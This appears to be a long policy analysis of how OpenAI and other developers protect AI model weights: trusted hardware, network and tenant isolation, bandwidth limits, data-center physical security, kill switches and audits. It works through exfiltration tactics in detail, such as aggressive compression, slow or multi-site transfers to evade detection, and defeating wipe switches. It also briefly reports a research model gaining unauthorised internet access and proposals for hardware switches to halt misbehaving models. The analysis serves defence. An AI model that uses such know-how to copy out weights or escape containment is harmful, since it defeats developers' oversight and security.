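*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that such systems also make weights more secure. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is closer to OpenAI's 2024 request because it discusses in detail how a developer can keep weights secret from a cloud provider and who should control the keys. However, it is a design guide and does not show that Anthropic runs its own models this way.

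Cohere, a Canadian developer, has been more open than OpenAI about how outsiders will check its service. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) reports that the company added confidential computing in September 2026 to Model Vault, which runs models for one customer at a time. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see the customer's data. It plans to open-source all the software that serves the model, so that auditors can confirm that the software does not log, export or leak prompts.

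Public code helps only if someone finds the flaws in it and the provider uses the TEE. Miller describes failures at several smaller companies in November 2026. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies, disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Phala, whose dstack software was one of the targets of TEE.fail, was apparently among the three. The Phala server that attackers breached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE.

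NEAR AI did have its TEE switched on, but an attacker combined a flaw in the company's proxy with another in the model-serving software to run malicious code inside the protected environment. If that machine had held secret weights, the attacker could probably have read them. Volunteer auditors had noticed in August that part of the serving software required no password, but they missed how an outsider could exploit it.

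At Venice, another provider, the company's own server could replace the key that encrypted the model's answers, so an insider or intruder could have read them. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

OpenAI can afford much more testing than these companies can. But outsiders could find the flaws at Venice and NEAR AI because they had access to the code and the attestation evidence. If OpenAI keeps its serving code secret, its customers will have to rely on the auditors OpenAI allows to see it.

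## Network and tenant isolation

Trusted hardware protects weights inside a machine. OpenAI's second measure covers the networks through which attackers get in and data gets out, as well as the boundaries between customers of the same cloud.

### Why OpenAI avoided the word "airgap"

Strictly speaking, an airgapped computer has no network connection to the outside world. People also use the term for networked systems that have no connection to the Internet. Los Alamos's copy of o3 runs on a classified network shared by researchers from several laboratories, so whether it is airgapped depends on the definition. OpenAI accepted that separating networks is a powerful way to protect sensitive systems, such as the controls of critical infrastructure. But it described "airgap" as "an underspecified term" that plays down the compromises needed to isolate a service people have to connect to.

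OpenAI asked for "flexible network isolation", which lets AI systems work while cut off from the Internet and other untrusted networks. Administrators still need management networks to update machines, restart them and read their logs, so OpenAI wanted similar protections for those networks. It also wanted to keep model weights from other tenants, the provider's unauthorized staff, and anyone using those employees' credentials.

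These goals are more useful than the word "airgap" because an auditor can check whether a route to the Internet exists. OpenAI did not specify which systems should work offline, saying only that this would not fit Internet-facing tools and might suit "the most sensitive workloads". A cluster that trains an unreleased model is the obvious candidate.

### Separating a cluster from the Internet

Segmentation divides a network into zones separated by firewalls that pass only approved traffic. An intruder who takes over a machine in one zone must then get through a firewall to reach the next. The zone that holds the model weights can have no route to the Internet, or a route only to allowlisted addresses, as in OpenAI's research clusters in June 2024.

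A cluster also needs cloud services such as storage, which often have public addresses. A private link connects the cluster to the service over the provider's internal network, so the cluster can use it without an Internet route. The owner can then configure the storage to reject all other connections.

An allowlist rule that permits traffic to a cloud storage service may also let a thief copy weights into the thief's own account there, because many customers use the same service. The rule has to specify the account as well as the service. Anthropic's February 2026 report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model lists controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

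Management networks need the same care because they often give access to servers below the operating system. Most servers contain a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. Someone who controls that computer may be able to take over the server without using the network that carries its ordinary traffic. A cluster is therefore poorly isolated if an employee's home laptop can reach its management network, even if its training jobs have no route to the Internet.

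These restrictions slow research. Someone has to check a new software library and copy it to an internal server before a researcher can use it. Engineers repairing a fault may have to use a special device or wait for a colleague's approval. In August 2026, after tightening security on the systems it uses to train and test models, OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused some uses of its models on research clusters, then reviewed each type of job to decide whether it could safely resume.

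### Separating one tenant from another

Cloud providers can separate tenants with containers, virtual machines or dedicated servers. A container, the cheapest option, is a package of software that runs in its own restricted space but shares the host's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. Containers start quickly and let a provider fit many customers onto one machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor keeps it separate from the others on the host. This leaves an attacker less shared software to exploit, but a virtual machine uses more memory than a container and takes longer to start. Giving a tenant a whole server is the most expensive choice if the tenant can't keep it busy.

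Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company that Google now owns, have twice found ways to escape from containers on machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Both flaws were in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a GPU. The first, CVE-2024-0132, let an attacker who got a malicious container to run on a vulnerable machine escape from the container and take control of the host. Wiz said it affected more than 35% of cloud environments. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch later that month (Apostol, 2024, *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments*).

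The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, had the same result and received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces it to a subtle misconfiguration in the toolkit and calls it a systemic risk because many cloud companies build their AI services on this software. The researchers demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin in 2025 and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), warned of data tampering and information disclosure.

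When several customers share a machine, an attacker who controls the host can access the other customers' containers, including any weights loaded there. Services that host models are especially exposed because they run models that customers upload, and an uploaded model can contain code. In a conference talk, Ben-Sasson and Riancho of Wiz listed Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core among the hosted AI services in which they had found vulnerabilities.

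NVIDIA's patch for the first flaw did not prevent the second, found less than a year later in the same toolkit. OpenAI wanted cloud architectures to go beyond patches and "eliminate classes of vulnerabilities" that could let someone with access to one tenant steal weights from another. A provider can do this for container escapes by running each tenant's containers inside that tenant's own virtual machine, so that no two tenants share a kernel. An attacker who escapes a container then gains access only to that virtual machine and still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach another tenant.

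A developer as large as OpenAI can afford to rent whole servers, which reduces the risk from other tenants on the same machine. It may still share storage systems, internal networks and management software with other tenants. Renting whole servers also doesn't protect OpenAI from its own less trusted programs. If an experiment escapes its container on a research machine, it can reach whatever else OpenAI keeps on that machine.

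### The provider's own staff

Hypervisors and firewalls offer little protection against the people who administer them. TEEs are the main technical barrier against administrators, though attacks on AMD's and Intel's processors have exposed their limits. The other controls make stolen credentials less useful. Anthropic's February 2026 list includes a rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. The company also requires people with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour.

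These rules work well against a criminal who steals an employee's login and tries to use it from another country, but less well against a cloud engineer who normally works inside the approved network, or a spy who has taken over that engineer's computer. A developer can impose its own login rules on the provider's staff only by contract. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, companies that host its models must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats, audit logs, and approval procedures for access to model deployments. Anthropic then depends on the host to apply them.

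### Limiting how much data can leave

An attacker who gets past all these barriers still has to move the weights out, and limiting outgoing bandwidth slows that down.

The 500 GB model from the earlier example is 4 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data center, an attacker could copy it out in about 67 minutes, possibly before anyone has read the alert. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 46 days. That gives the security team time to notice an unexplained flow of data and cut it off, and an incomplete file is worth much less than a complete one.

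A thief can shorten the time needed to copy out a model's weights by compressing them. Developers already compress models for everyday use, but only as far as the model can still run quickly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* points out that a thief can compress the weights further, because the model doesn't have to run until the thief has rebuilt and retrained it. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.6%.

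The paper also gives the thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the defender's fixed probability of noticing the theft each day and T is the number of days the theft takes. The table applies this formula to a model with a trillion parameters and a limit of 1 megabit per second, assuming for illustration that p is 5%.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time to send | Chance of avoiding detection |
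|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the original file) | 500 GB | 46 days | 9% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 13 days | 51% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 28 hours | 94% |

The last row is speculative. The researchers suggest that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter. They base this on how close the compressed numbers stay to the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the repaired model. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would be bad for the developers with the most to lose. The second row is better supported, though the evidence comes from a much smaller model, and the thief already has an even chance at that level of compression.

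A speed limit doesn't restrict the total amount of data a patient thief can take. At 1 megabit per second, a thief can send 3.9 TB in a year, or nearly eight copies of the file. Sending data at a tenth of the permitted speed makes the traffic harder to distinguish from ordinary use and so lowers p. At that speed, the uncompressed file takes 15 months to send, and the developer will probably have released something better by then.

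A limit on the total amount of data leaving the data center closes this gap. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they used. The limit holds even if the attacker controls every server inside, provided that they can't compromise the device that counts the data. It doesn't cover data carried out of the building on a drive.

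Strict bandwidth limits are hard to combine with a public service. If each user receives 50 tokens of text per second, at about four characters each, that is 1,600 bits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would serve only about 600 users at once. A million users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who hid data in 1% of that traffic could send the 500 GB file in three days. Images, audio and video need far more capacity and give a thief more room to hide data.

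*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a way to ease this conflict. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so a developer can compress its model's answers and tighten the limit. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker "gateway" model. The gateway writes the user's text and gets help from the stronger model only through questions whose answers contain a limited number of bits. The stronger model's weights could then sit behind a very strict limit, though users would get text written by the weaker model.

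### Who has adopted these limits

Anthropic announced what it called "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but did not publish the permitted speed. It said its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It expected eventually to lower the limits enough that a thief could hardly finish before being noticed, even after compromising much of the company's systems. The work had also forced its staff to find out where data was leaving the company's internal systems, which helped them detect other problems.

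Anthropic still listed the limits in February 2026 and described its weights as "multi-terabyte". A 2 TB file would take about six months to transfer at 1 megabit per second, so the limits protect the largest models most, at least before compression. But Anthropic designed this set of protections against criminals, corporate spies and other attackers without a state's full resources. It said it would need to do more to stop nation-states and sophisticated insiders, the attackers OpenAI's proposals were aimed at.

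OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research clusters describes limits on where data may go but not on how much may leave. In August 2026, while developing Astra, the company added restricted network access and stronger encryption of weights for its more capable models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI may well limit bandwidth too without saying so, since companies have reason to keep such details from attackers.

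Both companies have also moved toward full isolation. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks and that its bandwidth limits were a step in that direction. In May 2026, it said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It still built prototypes and ran its usual kinds of work in them to measure the loss of productivity. In October it said it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It did not say how much the prototypes had reduced productivity, and it had put off the physical security that such an environment would need.

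EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access since autumn 2026, after a research model gained limited access. This is close to the offline operation that OpenAI described in 2024. The 2024 proposal was meant to keep thieves out and the new restriction is meant to contain the models, but the same barrier helps with both. It covers only the research stage, and employees later use the models with access to the internet and company systems.

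### From one cloud to many

OpenAI's research clusters ran on Azure when it described them in June 2024, so it had to consider the networks, administrators and identity system of one main provider. It has since signed contracts with several others. CoreWeave announced a contract worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, and Amazon announced one worth $38 billion that November. OpenAI also agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI considered financing data centers itself but found that lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. This arrangement saved OpenAI money but gave it less control over the buildings. OpenAI says that working with many partners helps it build faster, reduces risk and keeps its options open as technology changes.

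Using several cloud providers is mostly bad for the security of model weights. Each provider has its own hypervisor, private links and permission system, so OpenAI has to express the same rule several times in different forms, and a mistake in any of them may expose the model. Each provider also has its own staff, and the risk of a breach rises with each one that holds a copy. In a hypothetical case where five providers each held a copy and each had an independent 2% chance per year of a breach that exposed it, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be almost 10%.

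Keeping the file at more sites also weakens limits on outgoing data. A thief who has broken into five sites, each with a limit of 1 megabit per second, can take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in nine days instead of 46. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to count the total data leaving all its sites, even though different companies run the networks.

OpenAI can reduce the risk by keeping its most valuable models with fewer providers, though this leaves it somewhat less choice about where to run them. It has adopted a version of this policy for OpenAI for Countries, its program for building data centers with foreign governments and companies. OpenAI says nobody in the program will access its models' weights without its direct approval. It reviews each deployment beforehand, because some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations.

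## Physical and operational security of data centers

OpenAI's third measure covers the data center building and the people who work in it. Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying a drive out, and a fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 TB, twice the size of the 500 GB model in the earlier examples.

OpenAI proposed two sets of controls to protect data centers against insider threats. The conventional controls were fortification, access controls, constant monitoring, bans on bringing data-bearing devices in or out, data destruction and two-person rules. The second set consisted of research areas, which were supply chain verification and the use of remote "kill switches" and tamper-evident systems to isolate a site or wipe its data.

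### Guards, doors and drives

OpenAI did not say how strict the conventional controls should be. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is much more specific. It covers the highest of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, which is for defending against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. Its building rules come from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for handling intelligence secrets. Machines with access to the weights sit inside an enclosure with no gaps and normally no windows. People enter through mantraps, small spaces between two interlocking doors, and nobody may be inside alone. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked away. A running server presumably counts as being in the open. Even 5 minutes leaves little margin, because an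 attacker can fit a memory interposer in minutes.

The draft also requires shielding against radio leaks, which OpenAI's lists omit. Computers give off faint radio signals, and a nearby receiver can sometimes recover data from them. Racks for the most valuable models would have to weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, data center standards rarely recommend enough shielding outside classified sites.

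A ban on data-bearing devices is hard to apply in a data center because the equipment itself stores data. When a drive fails, a technician has to remove it, and if the operator returns it to the manufacturer under warranty, the data leaves with it. Destroying drives on site avoids this. Strict network limits create another exception to the ban. Thiergart and colleagues would allow very large transfers between protected sites only on encrypted physical media, so a courier would have to carry model weights that can't be sent over the network, as one did when OpenAI's o3 went to Los Alamos. A thief could target the courier but would also need the encryption key.

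Two-person rules force a dishonest employee to recruit a colleague. They work less well if the same two people always share a shift, so US government guidance suggests rotating the pairs. OpenAI's security terms for suppliers require annual training, confidentiality agreements and, where the law allows, background screening. These are ordinary business precautions, and a trained spy could probably pass them. Thiergart and colleagues propose deeper checks but doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

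Familiar controls can also fail because of bad installation. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group, describes facial recognition cameras mounted 18 feet up and perimeter systems that don't work until after the data center has opened. Its members sell security equipment, so they benefit from such criticism, but an inspector could easily confirm these faults. Operators seem to be paying more attention. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, a data center professionals' association, 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years, though this figure doesn't show how well the new requirements work.

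### Checking hardware before using it

Supply chain verification confirms that a server is the one its manufacturer built and that nobody altered it on the way. Attestation should catch a counterfeit GPU or one with altered firmware, but it may not reveal an extra component on the circuit board, so someone has to inspect the hardware itself. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also recommend that developers test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the chips block the host from accessing their memory and reject unsigned firmware.

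Inspecting a random sample of servers works well against a supplier that passes off thousands of counterfeits, but poorly against a targeted attack. Suppose a spy agency alters 5 servers in a shipment of 10,000, and the operator X-rays 500 at random. The chance of examining at least one altered server is about 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. To raise that chance to 95%, the operator would have to examine about 4,500 servers.

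An inspector also needs to know what an untampered chip looks like. If an attacker changes the chip's design or works inside the factory, every chip may contain the same back door, so comparing chips with each other may not reveal it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a back door could bypass every other protection. OpenAI is better placed to check Jalapeño, which it helped design, than other companies' chips, but it still depends on the factory to build the chip as designed.

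### Cutting off or wiping a site

An operator isolates a data center by shutting down its outside connections, which stops data from leaving over the network. The operator can reverse this quickly. Wiping the weights is more drastic, and the developer needs a copy elsewhere. Overwriting every drive could take hours, so a practical system would keep the weights encrypted and destroy the keys, making the stored files unreadable almost at once. It would also have to clear the unencrypted weights from the memory of running machines. Neither isolation nor wiping recovers weights that a thief has already taken.

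An intruder can block a remote command to wipe a data center by cutting its cables first. The operator could instead design the site to wipe itself when it stops receiving a regular signal, but then anyone who cut the cables could destroy the data. A safer design would wipe the site only if it loses contact and also detects an intrusion.

Attackers could also use the switch. A rival state that wanted to delay a developer's work rather than steal it would need only the credentials to trigger a wipe. An intruder might also isolate the site to lock out remote security staff while an accomplice works inside. Requiring two people to approve the command makes such misuse harder but slows the response to a real theft. One compromise is to let one person isolate a site but require two to wipe it.

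OpenAI wanted tamper-evident systems that react to tampering, for example a sensor that erases a server's keys when the case opens. An ordinary tamper-evident seal only shows that someone has opened a case, so it is useless unless someone inspects it. Systems that react create a risk of false alarms. If a site has 10,000 servers and each sensor gives one false alarm per century, the site will have about 100 false alarms a year. This is a nuisance if each alarm wipes a single server, but if any alarm can wipe the whole site, the site will be wiped about twice a week.

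The operator could require alarms from two servers in the same rack within an hour before triggering a wipe. With ten servers per rack, random faults would then cause a wipe about once in a thousand years. But a power surge or bad software update could set off many sensors at once, and a thief could avoid triggering a wipe by opening one server a night. Technicians also need a way to turn off the sensors during repairs, and an attacker would try to copy it.

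Even isolation can be expensive, because it can leave chips idle. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a data center project in Abu Dhabi involving OpenAI, could have about 100,000 NVIDIA chips, according to a Reuters estimate cited by TechSpot. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, leaving them all idle for a day would cost $7.2 million. The Foundation for American Innovation says the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for accelerators that handle the most valuable models, but let each organization decide whether tampering should trigger erasure.

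### Three meanings of "kill switch"

People also use "kill switch" for a way to halt a running AI system or to disable a chip remotely. These differ from OpenAI's 2024 proposal in their purpose and in who would control them:

| | Isolating or wiping a data center | Halting an AI system | Disabling a chip remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Intruders and dishonest insiders | A model that misbehaves | Smuggling, or misuse by the chip's owner |
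| Who controls it | The developer or site operator | The developer running the model | The chip maker or a government |
| Cost of a false alarm | Lost computing time, or all data on the site | Work since the last saved copy | Use of the chip |

In September 2025, Richard Ho proposed building real-time kill switches into the orchestration fabric of AI clusters, according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. This fabric is the layer that coordinates work across many chips. Ho said that "the models are really devious" and that today's safety software assumes operators can shut the systems down. He wanted the hardware to guarantee that they can, and also wanted chips to detect unusual patterns of computation and memory use. His proposal concerned the cluster, and did not call for chip makers to keep control of hardware they had sold. The headline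 of TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* could suggest a remote off switch in every chip, because it refers to kill switches "built into hardware".

Under the controls OpenAI announced in August 2026, it halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Halting by default makes sense because staff can usually restart the work. But in 30 minutes, a thief could send out 225 GB at 1 gigabit per second, more than the whole trillion-parameter model after compression to 144 GB. The rule therefore protects weights only if the developer also limits outgoing traffic.

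### NVIDIA's refusal

NVIDIA publicly rejected remote switches in its chips in August 2025. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, while US policymakers were considering tracking requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes NVIDIA's statement to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer.

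In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure. Hospitals and air-traffic systems use NVIDIA's GPUs, and an attacker who learned to operate the switch could turn those GPUs off. Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the public distrusted it. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as remote wiping on a phone, but compared a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

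The case for a switch that disables chips is that export controls are hard to enforce after a sale. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a buyer elsewhere can resell them. With a switch, the government could disable chips after discovering they had been smuggled, and that risk would give buyers less reason to pay for them.

Reber's argument is convincing against a secret or permanent switch in every chip, since a single stolen key could affect an enormous number of machines. The Clipper Chip is a weaker precedent because it gave the government access to private data, which a kill switch need not do. A switch that was built only into exported chips and operated jointly by several parties would be less dangerous than the one Reber described, but it would still be a tempting target. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers. Its customers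 already have to trust it not to sign malicious firmware, although they can decide when to install an update.

None of this rules out OpenAI's proposed switch for data centers, because the developer or operator would control it. But the warning about single points of failure applies to any switch that can wipe a whole site.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on chip security, would require a way to locate chips, but not a way to turn them off. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year after the bill became law to require that exported chips have a mechanism for reliably detecting illegal diversion. The options include periodic audits and location checks by "ping".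 Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could hide the evidence before inspectors arrived.

A ping check can use timing to limit how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone has extracted its signing key.

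The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Committee members wanted to add the bills to the annual defense package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

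The act is about smuggling and would not directly protect weights, but a reliable location check could help a developer withhold decryption keys from machines outside approved sites. The verifier would need to be close to those sites, because a radius of 1,000 km is too large to show that a machine is in a particular building.

### What OpenAI has promised for its sites

OpenAI described its plans for Stargate, its data center program with partners such as Oracle and SoftBank, in its March 2025 security update. It covered data centers abroad in OpenAI's security paper for OpenAI for Countries that May. Some of the statements are specific enough to check, though mostly by someone with access to OpenAI's records:

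| Statement | Date | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains access to OpenAI's systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval | May 2025 | Yes, by comparing access logs with approvals |
| OpenAI evaluates the risk before deploying each new model | May 2025 | Yes, from dated evaluations |
| OpenAI works with US agencies that oversee export controls | May 2025 | Partly; the agencies could confirm contact |
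| OpenAI will invest "significantly" in physical security and protection against insider and supply chain threats | May 2025 | No; it gives no amount or target |
| Physical safeguards will evolve "in tandem" with AI capabilities where OpenAI expands its infrastructure | March 2025 | No; it gives no measure |
| Strategies include advanced access controls, monitoring and a focus on secure supply chains | March 2025 | Only whether some controls exist, not whether they are adequate |

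The May paper links to the 2024 post, but neither that paper nor the March update mentions kill switches, tamper-evident systems or two-person rules. OpenAI's job advertisements are more concrete. One, for a regional physical security lead, covers vehicle controls, barriers, secure doors, mantraps and site audits. Another is for a *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* to set architecture standards across its data centers. These advertisements show that OpenAI wants conventional controls and common rules for them, but not how much of this it has put in place.

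External standards for AI data centers are still incomplete. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computing environment but leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a later project. The Security Industry Association (2026) has published general principles as a basis for more detailed guidance.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to make the highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. They warn that developers cannot add some protections to finished buildings at short notice, so decisions about sites now under construction matter. They acknowledge Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, though this does not imply that Stuckey endorses the whole draft. The draft would let a developer's own security chief certify a building, and they leave open whether this gives outsiders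 any real assurance.

### Attacks on data centers

OpenAI's two lists barely address military attacks from the air. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes took down two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026).

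In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. The Guard had not previously named a specific installation as a target, according to The Next Web (2026). No attack had occurred when the OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded the threat. In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers of the Russian Internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

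Mantraps and background checks do not stop drone strikes. Although a strike is an unlikely way to steal model weights, and the developer will normally have copies elsewhere, it can leave drives in a damaged building with no working alarms while emergency crews come and go.

A government could also seize a site. Under a Russian decree signed in August 2026, the state can temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*).

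A remote wipe is most useful when attackers seize a data center abroad, because the owner cannot send guards and loses little by erasing a site it no longer controls. However, the command may not arrive if the attack has cut the power or the network. Keeping the decryption keys in another country is more reliable. A server that loses power also loses the unencrypted weights in its memory, and when it restarts, the key service can withhold the key. This does not protect weights on machines that the attackers keep running.

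## Audits and standards made for AI

OpenAI's fourth measure would have outside auditors check the security of data centers. OpenAI wrote that AI infrastructure "must be audited for and compliant with applicable security standards". A developer that rents a data center cannot easily check the provider's locks, networks and staff itself, and a provider with hundreds of customers could not let each of them try.

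OpenAI named two possible sources for the AI-specific standards it expected. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that writes security guidance for cloud computing, had an AI Safety Initiative with OpenAI on its executive committee. NIST was preparing an AI supplement to SP 800-218, its guide to secure software development. Both organizations have since published their work, but a developer can't learn much from either one about whether a foreign state could steal its model weights.

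### What an ordinary audit certifies

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are the most common general security audits. For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its systems and controls, and an accounting firm tests them against criteria such as security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body certifies that a company identifies its risks, decides what to do about each one and reviews the results.

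In both cases, the company chooses which systems the audit covers and has a large say in the controls. Suppose its rules require two managers to approve any access to the storage that holds its weights. The auditor might pick 25 of the year's 2,000 grants and check that each has two approvals. This would probably show whether managers often ignore the rule. But if a spy obtained a single improper grant, the sample would have only a 1.25% chance of including it. A spy who got in through an unknown flaw in the hypervisor wouldn't need a grant, and the auditor would find nothing wrong in the records.

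ISO 27001 also lets a company accept risks that it considers too expensive to remove. A company could decide that it can't stop a foreign intelligence service, document that decision properly and still pass. A certificate is decent evidence that a company takes routine precautions that stop many criminals, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, but weak evidence of protection against the state-backed attackers that RAND's highest security level assumes.

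### What OpenAI's certificates cover

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists most of the company's certificates, and its *Product compliance status* (2026) adds the company's approvals under FedRAMP, the US government's program for vetting cloud services.

| Certificate or report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The API and ChatGPT business products |
| ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 (privacy) | Management systems for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
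| ISO 42001 (AI management) | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| FedRAMP Low and Moderate | Government versions of ChatGPT and the API |
| PCI-DSS (payment security) | Parts of ChatGPT that support payments |
| Cloud Security Alliance STAR Level 1 | The API and ChatGPT business products |

None of these descriptions mentions the research environment, where OpenAI trains its models. The status page, dated 28 July 2026, lists ten products and no training clusters. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was "exploring compliance regimes" for that environment. It called the protection of weights "a bespoke security problem" and was considering a mix of existing standards and custom controls. Two years later, its public list of certificates included none for the research environment.

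OpenAI has outsiders test its research environment. It reported a penetration test in June 2024, and OpenAI (2025) mentioned a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, among its safeguards for training environments. A good penetration test gives better evidence than a SOC 2 report of how well a system would resist determined attackers, because the testers try to break in. But without the findings, the public can't tell how hard the testers tried or how far they got.

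An auditor who examines the infrastructure of OpenAI's API will probably test some of the controls that protect deployed weights, since the API runs on machines that hold them. It is hard to know how thorough those tests are, because the latest SOC 2 report, for July 2025 to June 2026, is available on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* only to users with an account.

The ISO 42001 certificate comes closest to covering research, since it includes OpenAI's models and its role as a producer of AI. However, ISO 42001 is about managing AI responsibly through policies, risk assessments and assigned duties, so a company can meet it without showing that its model weights are hard to steal.

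OpenAI nevertheless cites its general audits as evidence that it protects weights. Its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework describes the security program that protects them as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and supported by SOC 2 evaluations. A company can align a program with a standard without having an auditor certify all of it. Readers could easily conclude that auditors had certified the research clusters, but the published scopes do not support that conclusion.

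OpenAI made a stronger commitment in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. For models with "High" capability, which could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, OpenAI requires regular third-party audits of its security controls and promises to publish a summary of key findings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. The audit requirement has the same weakness, because OpenAI could arguably satisfy it with an ordinary SOC 2 audit.

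### NIST's guide for model developers

NIST published its AI supplement on 26 July 2024 as SP 800-218A. Public consultation on the draft began on 29 April, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. OpenAI's post four days later therefore endorsed work that was already well advanced.

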